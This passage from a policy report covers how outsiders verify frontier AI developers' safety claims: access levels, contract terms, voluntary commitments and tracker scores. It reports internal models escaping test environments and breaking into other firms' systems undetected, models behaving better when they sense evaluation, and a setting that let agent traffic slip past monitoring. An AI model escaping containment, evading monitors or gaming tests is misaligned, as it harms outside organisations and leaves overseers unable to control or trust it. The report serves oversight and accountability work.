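# How AI developers have accepted or resisted outside verification of their models

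## What it means for outsiders to verify an AI model

External verification of an AI model means that people whom the developer neither employs nor controls check the developer's claims about the model. This report covers the developers that train the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, and Chinese firms such as Alibaba and Moonshot. They make many of their safety claims in system cards (some call them model cards), which describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Other claims appear in safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Since 2023 the leading developers have repeatedly promised to let outsiders test their models and check these claims.

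Few organisations do this work. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and, more recently, how developers control the models they use in-house. Apollo Research (2024) says it evaluates risks from deceptively aligned AI, meaning models that seem to share their developers' aims but do not. Two governments also run testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The think tank IAPS says in its briefing *Evaluation Awareness* that METR, Apollo and CAISI lack the time and access they need to test rigorously.

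### Why a developer's own word is weak evidence

A developer chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, and it has a product to sell. Even if its statements are true, a reader cannot tell whether they are complete or selective.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, gives an example. OpenAI reported that its monitoring left less than 0.1% of traffic uncovered. But in July 2026, internal OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's monitors did not detect it. The monitors that read the models' written reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity tests involved. The percentage may have been accurate for the traffic it counted, but it did not reveal this gap.

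Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes at about the same time. In *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, 2026), Holz credited the companies for reporting them but pointed out that nobody outside the labs could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

Even the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, accepts that outside assessors bring independent methods, specialised expertise and a fresh perspective, though it sees them as a complement to internal teams, who know the systems far better. Apollo Research argues that an outsider can also examine material the developer could never publish and report only the conclusion, which makes the developer's claim somewhat more credible without revealing the material.

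### What there is to check

Whether a model is safe is too broad a question for any one test to answer. It includes at least five narrower questions, and evidence about one often doesn't help answer another.

- Dangerous capabilities. Can the model help someone make a pathogen, or break into a network unaided? Evaluators set it tasks and score the results. A low score means little if the model was refusing to try.
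- Safeguards against misuse. Do the refusals and filters hold up when someone attacks them? Here the evaluator needs the safeguards switched on, exactly as the public will meet them.
- Behaviour and stated values. Developers say how their models ought to behave, for example that they should be honest and accept human oversight. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrows this to whether a model ever tries to subvert its own or its successors' alignment and controls.
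- Internal practices. Does the company monitor the AI agents that write its code and run its experiments? Does anybody read the alerts, and how soon?
- Identity. Is the model now in use the one that the evaluators tested? Developers keep changing their products after release. UK AISI has suggested fresh tests after significant changes such as a model update, a new tool like web search, or a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

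### Levels of access

The lowest level of access is the public interface, which anyone with an account can use once the model is released. It suits tests of safeguards but is poor for measuring capabilities, because the safeguards interfere and the evaluator can't tell which version of the model is answering. It can also expose the evaluator's test questions to the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that evaluators need privacy too, partly to protect the integrity of their held-back questions.

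The next level of access up is an early interface without safeguards. The developer lets evaluators test an unreleased model, ideally a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse requests. The forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* sets this as the minimum that outsiders should get, with any filters around the model also turned off. Testing before release is called pre-deployment testing, and most outside evaluations so far have been roughly of this type. Developers have allowed evaluators anywhere from no time to more than 20 working days. In a few days, an evaluator can run tests it has already built, but designing new ones or finding out why a result looks odd takes longer.

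The next level adds the model's reasoning text and its checkpoints, the versions saved at different points in training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text helps to expose behaviour that doesn't show in the answer. Charnock and colleagues report that in METR's tests, monitors that could read an agent's reasoning caught 80% of bad behaviour on average, compared with 52% without it.

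The argument for giving outsiders earlier checkpoints comes mainly from Apollo Research. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. First, some of the worst risks arise while the company is using the model internally, long before public release. Second, many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. Third, models increasingly show "evaluation awareness", meaning they can distinguish tests from real use and may behave better in tests.

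Checkpoints matter most for the last of these. During one phase of training of OpenAI's o3 model, the rate at which its reasoning mentioned that it was under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator with several checkpoints can track a trend like that, but one with only the final checkpoint may miss it, because a tendency can grow during training and then disappear from the written reasoning while the behaviour remains. Apollo is paid to do this kind of work and so has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about the Hugging Face break-in is hard to dispute. The break-in happened during internal testing, so any test of the finished product would have come too late.

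The highest level of access includes training records and staff. Charnock and colleagues describe three channels of access: the live systems, the people who run them, and internal documents such as incident logs. An outsider who has all three on terms close to those of the developer's own researchers has employee-like access. An outsider who works inside the company for a sustained period is an embedded evaluator. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators.

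A flaw that METR found at Anthropic in March 2026 shows why the top level matters for internal practices. Changing a single setting made internal agents' traffic appear to come from somewhere else, which made monitoring much less likely to cover it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR could not have found it by questioning the model through an interface.

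Open weights, the release of a model's parameters for anyone to run, give outsiders some of these levels of access but not others. Outsiders can test the model's capabilities for as long as they like, without permission, and can examine its internal workings. But they learn nothing about how the company monitors its own agents, and they see the training records only if the developer publishes those too.

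### The terms that decide what access is worth

Access comes with a contract, and two documents from September 2026 offer standards for judging one. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter dated 18 September with more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The GovAI paper came out three days later.

| Term | AI Evaluator Forum letter | Charnock and colleagues |
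|---|---|---|
| Timing | No schedule | Continuous presence; failing that, periodic reviews plus extra ones after incidents or major changes |
| Scope | Models, serious incidents, and company practices from training to safeguards; several evaluators with different expertise | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on them, and model alignment |
| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees, except for customers' and other third parties' data | Equal to that of internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers; reasons for any refusal |
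| Pay and independence | No ownership by developers, no other significant business with them, no reward that depends on the findings | The same minimum, with disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| Redaction | Time-limited, and only for intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security or public safety | Narrowly defined, never because a finding is unfavourable; the evaluator says whether the cuts matter |
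| Publication | Evaluator keeps full editorial control and may release findings and evidence | Detailed public report at least every quarter, and a published response from the developer |

The letter and the paper are not independent of each other. Markus Anderljung of GovAI signed the letter and co-wrote the paper, and the paper takes its minimum for independence from the forum. Several signatories also run organisations that could expect to do the embedding. Still, most of the terms have precedents in older industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and American bank examiners work permanently inside the largest banks.

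If the developer decides when a review happens, it can invite evaluators when it expects good results. Charnock and colleagues count this among the weaknesses of one-off reviews, along with how quickly findings go out of date as the company changes its systems.

Both documents allow a developer to fund its evaluator as long as the money does not depend on the result. An evaluator that hopes for another contract still has a motive to be lenient. The letter therefore calls for funding that will continue even after an unfavorable report, and for protection against retaliatory lawsuits. Evaluators can also take precautions themselves, as Apollo Research does by removing staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company under review.

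The redaction right, a developer's contractual power to remove material from a report before publication, probably causes most of the trouble. Even the letter allows cuts to protect intellectual property, and nearly everything about how a company trains a model is intellectual property, so a developer could respect that wording and still remove most of the evidence. OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Apollo, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), lets the company request cuts to the evidence behind a conclusion, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. An exit clause goes further and lets the developer block the findings altogether. Charnock and colleagues discuss such clauses as a way to persuade reluctant companies to take part, but ultimately recommend guarantees that developers cannot block publication.

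Developers have reasons to be careful. An evaluator who sits in the office overhears things and may later go to work for a competitor. Documents shared with an outsider can end up in court, as when a US judge made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on its data breach. And while outside access is voluntary, companies that grant it take on risks that others avoid. Charnock and colleagues propose supervised rooms, company laptops, and waiting periods before an evaluator can join a rival. But they argue that developers will largely have to bear the risk of embarrassment, because finding improprieties is part of the purpose of outside evaluation.

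### Access is not evidence

An evaluator could get all of these terms and still learn little, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests three questions: what exactly is the claim, what did the test measure, and what shows that the measurement supports the claim? Working in the developer's office does not in itself answer any of them. The methods are also new. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that there are many questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

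Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators set out to verify or falsify specific safety claims. It concedes that embedding may "not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

An invented case shows how much depends on the contract. A developer called Larkfield states that its monitors catch at least 90% of sabotage attempts by its internal AI agents, wherever in the company the agents work. An evaluator plants 200 attempts, 100 in the traffic of Larkfield's coding tool and 100 in its automated test runs. The monitors catch 95 in the coding tool and none in the test runs, where nobody had connected them.

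If the contract lets Larkfield cut only details that would help an attacker, the report gives both results, and they refute the claim that the monitor catches nine in ten. The probability that such a monitor would miss 100 in a row is 0.1 to the power of 100, which is effectively zero.

Suppose the test is the same, but the contract lets Larkfield remove anything confidential and bars the evaluator from mentioning the removals. Larkfield treats the layout of its test runs as confidential, so the published report omits it and gives only the result, that the monitors caught 95 attempts out of 100. That is true, but how much a report should change a reader's belief depends on the chance of seeing that report if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false because of a gap like this one. Here the same report would have appeared either way, so the ratio is about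 1, and a reader who began at even odds should stay there.

A small amendment would let the evaluator state that Larkfield had removed material that affects the conclusion. Readers would then at least know that the 95 did not settle the matter. Apollo Research calls such rights "meta-transparency", and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes them as an essential part of its work with OpenAI.

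### Hollow, delayed and declined offers

An offer of verification is hollow when a developer invites outsiders but they cannot see, or cannot publish, the evidence that would settle the claim. Larkfield's second contract is hollow. A review is also hollow if the public learns only that it took place, and Charnock and colleagues warn that such an announcement can create a false sense of security. Whether an offer is hollow depends on the claim being checked. Three weeks with an early interface without safeguards may be a good offer for a claim about hacking skills but a hollow one for a claim about internal monitoring.

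An offer is delayed when the access or the results come after the promised date or after the model's release. Results that come after release can still inform the public and prompt repairs, but they cannot affect the decision to release.

A developer declines an offer when it refuses a request for access or a check that other developers have accepted. A refusal provides no evidence about the model, but it makes clear to readers that they have only the developer's word.

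## What developers have promised outsiders since 2023

Most of the promises since 2023 are in four documents that governments persuaded AI developers to sign: two from the White House, one from a summit in Seoul and one from the European Union. A California law also imposes duties on large developers, whether or not they signed any of these documents.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, followed on 12 September. According to the White House's fact sheet, the companies promised "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", with independent experts doing part of the work.

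The document that the companies agreed to is weaker than that summary. They committed to developing a programme of red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its flaws. The programme should cover biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, a model's capacity to copy itself, and bias, and draw on "independent domain experts". The companies did not say how many experts they would use, how long the experts would have, or which version of a model they would see, and they did not promise that the experts could publish. They promised to report on their own safety evaluations when they released significant new models, which leaves the developer to describe what outsiders found. They also promised bounties or prizes for people who report flaws.

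In the July document, commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the examples of that frontier. It isn't clear what "current" means. If it means July 2023, the commitments cover every leading model of the past two years and many minor ones. If it means the day of release, they cover only a model that beats every rival, and would not apply to a new model that was second best in the world. The word "overall" would then also exempt a model that is ordinary at most tasks but unusually good at hacking.

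A developer would clearly break the pledge if it released the most powerful model on the market without any outside testing. Anything less is hard to call a breach, because an afternoon of testing by one hired biologist might satisfy the wording.

The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so the commitments did not lapse when a new president took office. No agency was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them. The closest to an enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which can act against companies that deceive consumers and has often done so over broken privacy promises. It would have to show that a company made a misleading claim that mattered to customers, which would be hard to do with a promise to develop a testing programme.

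### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included xAI, which had not joined the 2023 pledges, and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Nvidia and a few others joined later. The signatories defined frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so a model doesn't have to surpass them to qualify.

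The companies affirmed that they would follow current best practices, including "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats. They also agreed to assess risks before deploying a model and to consider results from independent evaluators and their home governments "as appropriate", wording that leaves the decision to the developer.

Paragraph VIII, the most specific clause about outsiders, requires companies to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing the model's risks, the adequacy of the company's safety framework, and whether the company follows that framework. A company could meet this commitment by saying that it involves no outsiders. Still, the signatories agreed to tell the public whether any outsider checks that they follow their own safety policies, which the 2023 commitments did not cover.

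Only one promise in the Seoul document has a deadline. The companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and anyone could check whether they had. The clauses on outsiders are harder to break. A company that said nothing would breach paragraph VIII, but one that gave a vague answer probably would not. The companies may also change their approach if they explain the change publicly, and they may withhold sensitive commercial information if they judge that the harm from disclosing it would be disproportionate to the benefit to society.

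Britain and South Korea took on no power to penalise signatories. A signatory that broke its promises risked bad publicity, mostly from independent trackers that compare companies' documents with their promises.

### The EU code of practice of 2025

The European Union's AI Act places extra legal duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, but the Act does not require that outsiders do any of this work.

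The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, goes further. Signing is voluntary, and companies that follow the code have an agreed way to show that they are complying with the EU AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, except in two situations.

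A developer may skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are already well understood and acceptable. Roughly, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and nothing known about its design or safeguards should make it more dangerous. This seems sensible because it spares developers from commissioning a full review of every small update. But the developer makes the comparison itself, so it can skip outside evaluation based on the kind of claim that outside evaluators would otherwise check.

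The developer may also go ahead if it has searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search. The developer must then count the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Even a search made in good faith could fail, since only a handful of organisations do this work, but a search could also fail because the developer offered too little time or insisted on terms that no serious evaluator would accept.

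In both situations the developer must justify itself in a report to the Commission's AI Office. The public is entitled to at most a summary, so few people may ever read a developer's approved reason for skipping outside tests.

The code's promises about testing after release are also the most generous to outsiders in any of the documents. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to its written reasoning where that exists, and in most cases to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish what they find. A developer's disclosure procedure may delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in exceptional cases, such as when publishing a finding would itself increase the danger. The American pledges contain no comparable limit. The requirement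 for an "adequate" number of evaluators is weak because each developer publishes its own criteria for choosing them and could set those criteria so that few qualify.

A signatory would break the code if it released a more dangerous model with no outside evaluation and no valid exemption, or if it threatened to sue an evaluator who had followed the rules. Breaking the code does not automatically break the law, but the company would lose its easiest way of showing that it complies. To enforce the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers over general-purpose models start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for models that were on the market before August 2025.

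xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, the one that concerns outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign the code, so it is not bound by the commitment to use them, but it must still comply with the Act and prove its compliance another way.

### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

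These companies must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", though the law does not require them to involve any. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

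A developer that used no outside evaluators and said so would therefore comply with SB 53. It would break the law if its report didn't address the use of evaluators, if it made a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, or if it failed to follow its own framework. The requirement to follow the framework may be the most useful part of the law for outsiders. If a company's framework says that independent experts will test every major model, skipping a test is illegal, even though the company made the promise voluntarily. This requirement also gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

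Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must say what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers therefore know when something is missing, a protection Apollo Research also wants in its contracts.

Only California's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For companies of this size, the fine matters less than a public finding that they misled people. The law's effect will depend on how the state applies it. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

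### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX), and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

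The Trump AI accord began with Meta, one of the companies it covers. Mark Zuckerberg started thinking about it the week before, at a White House state dinner for China's president Xi Jinping, according to a source in Gold (2026), *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. He pitched the idea at the dinner and then drafted the text, according to reports collected in Stan (2026), *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Microsoft and Amazon attended the September meeting but did not sign.

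The text fills a single page, plus a page of signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
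3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Under the accord's third layer, outsiders examine a company's controls on its models, including during training, whereas the White House commitments of 2023 were about testing the models. Mascellino connects the accord's language on hacking to the escapes from test environments that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed, including four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission.

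An auditor would need considerable access to judge such controls, but the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, include no promise of access. They also include no test of the auditor's independence and no right to publish the findings. The auditor reports to the board committee, so a company could receive a damning report, show it to its directors and comply fully with the accord without telling the public.

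The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also covers two different kinds of work. An evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research runs experiments on models and monitoring systems, while a compliance auditor usually checks a company's procedures against a written standard. Compliance auditors have complained that the accord defines their role too loosely. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, a *Fortune* opinion piece, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for rules on who may do the work, partly so that careless firms cannot undercut careful ones. Both writers work for firms that sell audits and would gain from stricter requirements. But their complaint is about cheaper competitors in their own trade, and it is consistent with the accord's text, which lets a developer choose any firm it considers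 independent and decide what that firm examines.

### The deadlines of December 2026

The September text set no deadlines. That changed on 3 December 2026, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, whose report broke the story and described the accord as nonbinding. The White House published the list of deadlines that evening.

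By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and should "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for auditors to finish an audit.

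It is slightly odd that companies must hire an auditor a month before they need any minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. There may be a good reason, since an auditor who arrives early could help expose weak standards. But an auditor who helps write the standards and then judges the company against them is partly checking their own work. The January board meeting could also take place before any audit is complete, in which case the directors would be reviewing the company's own account of its compliance.

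The accord now requires a company to have an auditor by 1 January 2027. A company could still comply while giving the auditor little to examine or postponing the board meeting, which it has only agreed to aim for. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether a company has hired an auditor unless the company names the firm and describes the contract.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and at first suggested that a committee of about ten people "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, for the Associated Press. On 4 October he instead announced the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC would head it. The director, Jay Clayton, chairs the force,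 and the FTC's Andrew Ferguson is one of three vice chairs. The force adopted a charter in mid-October and told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

The force cannot impose penalties under the accord. Ferguson's seat matters more than the warning because the FTC can act on deceptive claims. A company that advertised an independent audit that never took place would be a much better target than one that had been vague about red-teaming in 2023. But the FTC might not bring such a case, since its chairman would be suing a company over a pact that the president has held up as a success.

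### Who signed what

The table compares the developers' responses to the four voluntary documents. "Did not sign" means a company did not join but made no prominent public refusal. The EU column uses the August 2025 list of signatories. SB 53 has no column because companies do not choose whether it applies to them.

| Developer | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
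|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| xAI | Did not sign | Signed | Signed in part | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
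| Nvidia | Signed in September | Signed later | Did not sign | Signed |
| Zhipu | Not asked | Signed | Did not sign | Not asked |
| Alibaba and Moonshot | Not asked | Did not sign | Did not sign | Not asked |

xAI's absence in 2023 says little about its attitude, as Musk had announced the company less than two weeks before the July commitments and it had no model to test. The gaps in the Chinese rows need similar care. The White House sought its pledges from American companies and a few from allied countries, and Chinese developers have made separate commitments through an industry body at home.

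A developer's four signatures also amount to less than they seem to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each promised external red-teaming twice, but the European promise is the most detailed and the only one backed by a regulator.

### The case for voluntary commitments

The Trump administration defends self-policing as a deliberate choice, arguing that regulation would slow a technology that contributes to growth and in which the United States leads. Rugaber and colleagues reported that on the day of the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, which he expects to outdo the industrial revolution, and described it as a race with China in which there is no second place. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president made a similar case at the launch, preferring to work with AI companies rather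 than regulate them.

The administration objects to state laws in particular. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) defends an earlier executive order as protection against an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" of differing state rules. Developers would have a fair complaint if they had to satisfy fifty versions of SB 53, although a single federal law would also solve that problem.

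The Biden and Trump administrations have both used voluntary commitments. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, notes some continuity between the order Trump signed in June 2026 and the commitments Biden obtained in 2023, although the order criticizes Biden's approach.

The record partly supports the argument. The accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week, with deadlines little more than two months later. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 but could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Speed is useful when testing methods change every few months and a statute could lock in the wrong ones. A voluntary text can also attract companies that resist stricter texts. Meta would not sign the EU code, but it agreed to an external auditor in Washington.

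Meta's chief executive drafted the Washington accord, which commits developers to much less. The AP reporters noted that companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told them he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan, another professor at Southern California, however, thought the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate, including in safety.

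The signatories and the administration disagree about how far the accord goes. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Amodei's reading is consistent with the text, which states, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." If Congress does so, it will have to settle questions the companies left open in September, including what an auditor may see and whether anyone outside the companies' boards may read the report.

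## How independent trackers score the promises

Researchers and nonprofits run the independent trackers that check the White House and Seoul pledges. Most trackers give each developer a score or grade. They rely almost entirely on documents, so they can show that a developer has said nothing about outside testing but can rarely show that it did none.

### Thirty questions about the White House commitments

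*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scores all sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. The eight commitments are too loose to mark as kept or broken, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the original text. The red-teaming commitment became three indicators: whether the company runs internal red-teaming, whether it runs external red-teaming, and whether these exercises cover every risk on the White House's list.

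A company scored 1 on an indicator if it had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024, and 0 if it hadn't. Only the company's own documents counted, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team then settled their disagreements. A company's overall score is the share of the 30 indicators it satisfied.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%), and Apple scored lowest at 13%. xAI and the Chinese developers have no score because they never signed.

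Some of the numbers depend on how the researchers treated companies to which a promise hardly applied. The lowest average was for securing model weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy a model. The published abstract gives an average of 17%, with eleven companies at zero, which matches a count in which the software company Palantir scores zero. But in their detailed results, Wang and colleagues give Palantir full marks by default because, as far as they know, it doesn't develop frontier models. This raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero.

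Points given by default also explain most of the best result, an average of 92% for watermarking, which means marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can identify them. Half of the companies make no such content but received the points anyway. Four of Anthropic's 24 points came from this rule. Without those four indicators, it would have 20 out of 26, or 77%.

The six highest-scoring companies were also the six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. The scoring method accounts for a little of that gap, because membership counted as evidence for two indicators on sharing information, worth just under seven percentage points.

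### How a company earns the point for outside testing

The "External red-teaming" indicator comes closest to external verification. To earn the point, a company must describe a structured exercise devoted to external red-teaming and explain what the outsiders did. A bug bounty, which pays people who find and report flaws, does not count.

Eight companies earned the point, including OpenAI, which had set up a network of outside experts, and Anthropic, which had described its work with biosecurity specialists. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned it by taking part in one event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public contest at a hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023. Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI had not yet released the models that Wang and colleagues treat as the companies' flagships.

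IBM, by contrast, reported that it had hired an outside company to red-team its Granite model, but scored 0 because it did not explain how the testers worked. Salesforce reported two external exercises and scored 0 for the same reason. This strictness is defensible, because readers cannot judge a test that a company mentions but does not describe. Still, IBM's testers examined the model being scored, whereas the contestants in Las Vegas could not have examined Nvidia's.

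A developer could easily earn this point without giving outsiders meaningful access. Suppose it invites twenty biologists for an afternoon, gives them the public version of its model with every filter on, forbids them to publish, and then describes the afternoon in a blog post. That would satisfy the criterion, which doesn't depend on which version of the model the outsiders saw, how long they had, or whether they could report a bad result. A developer that gave an evaluator three weeks with an unfiltered model, but disclosed it in one sentence, would probably not earn the point.

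Only OpenAI and Anthropic satisfied the indicator on coverage of risks, which is harder to meet. Google had not shown that its exercises covered the effects of giving a model tools, and Meta had not shown that it tested either those effects or whether a model can copy itself. OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only companies credited for sharing information with government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, access to new models.

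The commitment on third-party reporting, which covers bug bounties, averaged 34%, and eight companies scored zero. This scoring seems too harsh, because the White House text lets a company either create a bounty for AI flaws or add AI to an existing bounty. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator, so Google and Meta, which had added AI to their existing programmes, received 50% even though they had arguably kept the promise in full. If either option earned full marks, the average would be 50%.

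### Grades and lists for the Seoul commitments

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, runs a tracker that gives companies letter grades for how well they have kept the commitments they made in Seoul in 2024. No company has a grade above B-, and six have an F. A single letter is easy to grasp but combines very different failures, such as missing the deadline for a safety framework and publishing one with vague thresholds.

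METR avoids that problem by giving no grades. It keeps a list of the safety frameworks that developers have published, which covered twelve companies by 2025. Anyone can check the list, and METR doesn't have to judge companies whose cooperation it needs for its evaluations. But a strict framework and an empty one each count as one entry, and the list doesn't show whether outsiders have any part in the process.

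The list is most useful for showing which developers are missing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, four of the nine developers it covers have no published framework. Two of them, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the French company Mistral, had promised in Seoul to publish one by February 2025. They still had not done so when the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

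### The AI Safety Index

The index covers much more than the Seoul pledges. For the July 2026 edition, the fourth, staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They used public documents and press reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the domain scores.

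The table shows the results alongside those of Wang and colleagues. Their percentages are based on evidence up to the end of 2024, and the letters are based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. A dash means the tracker did not score the company.

| Developer | White House commitments, overall | Red-teaming | Third-party reporting | AI Safety Index, overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
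| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | 100% | C | C+ | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 100% | C+ | C+ | B- |
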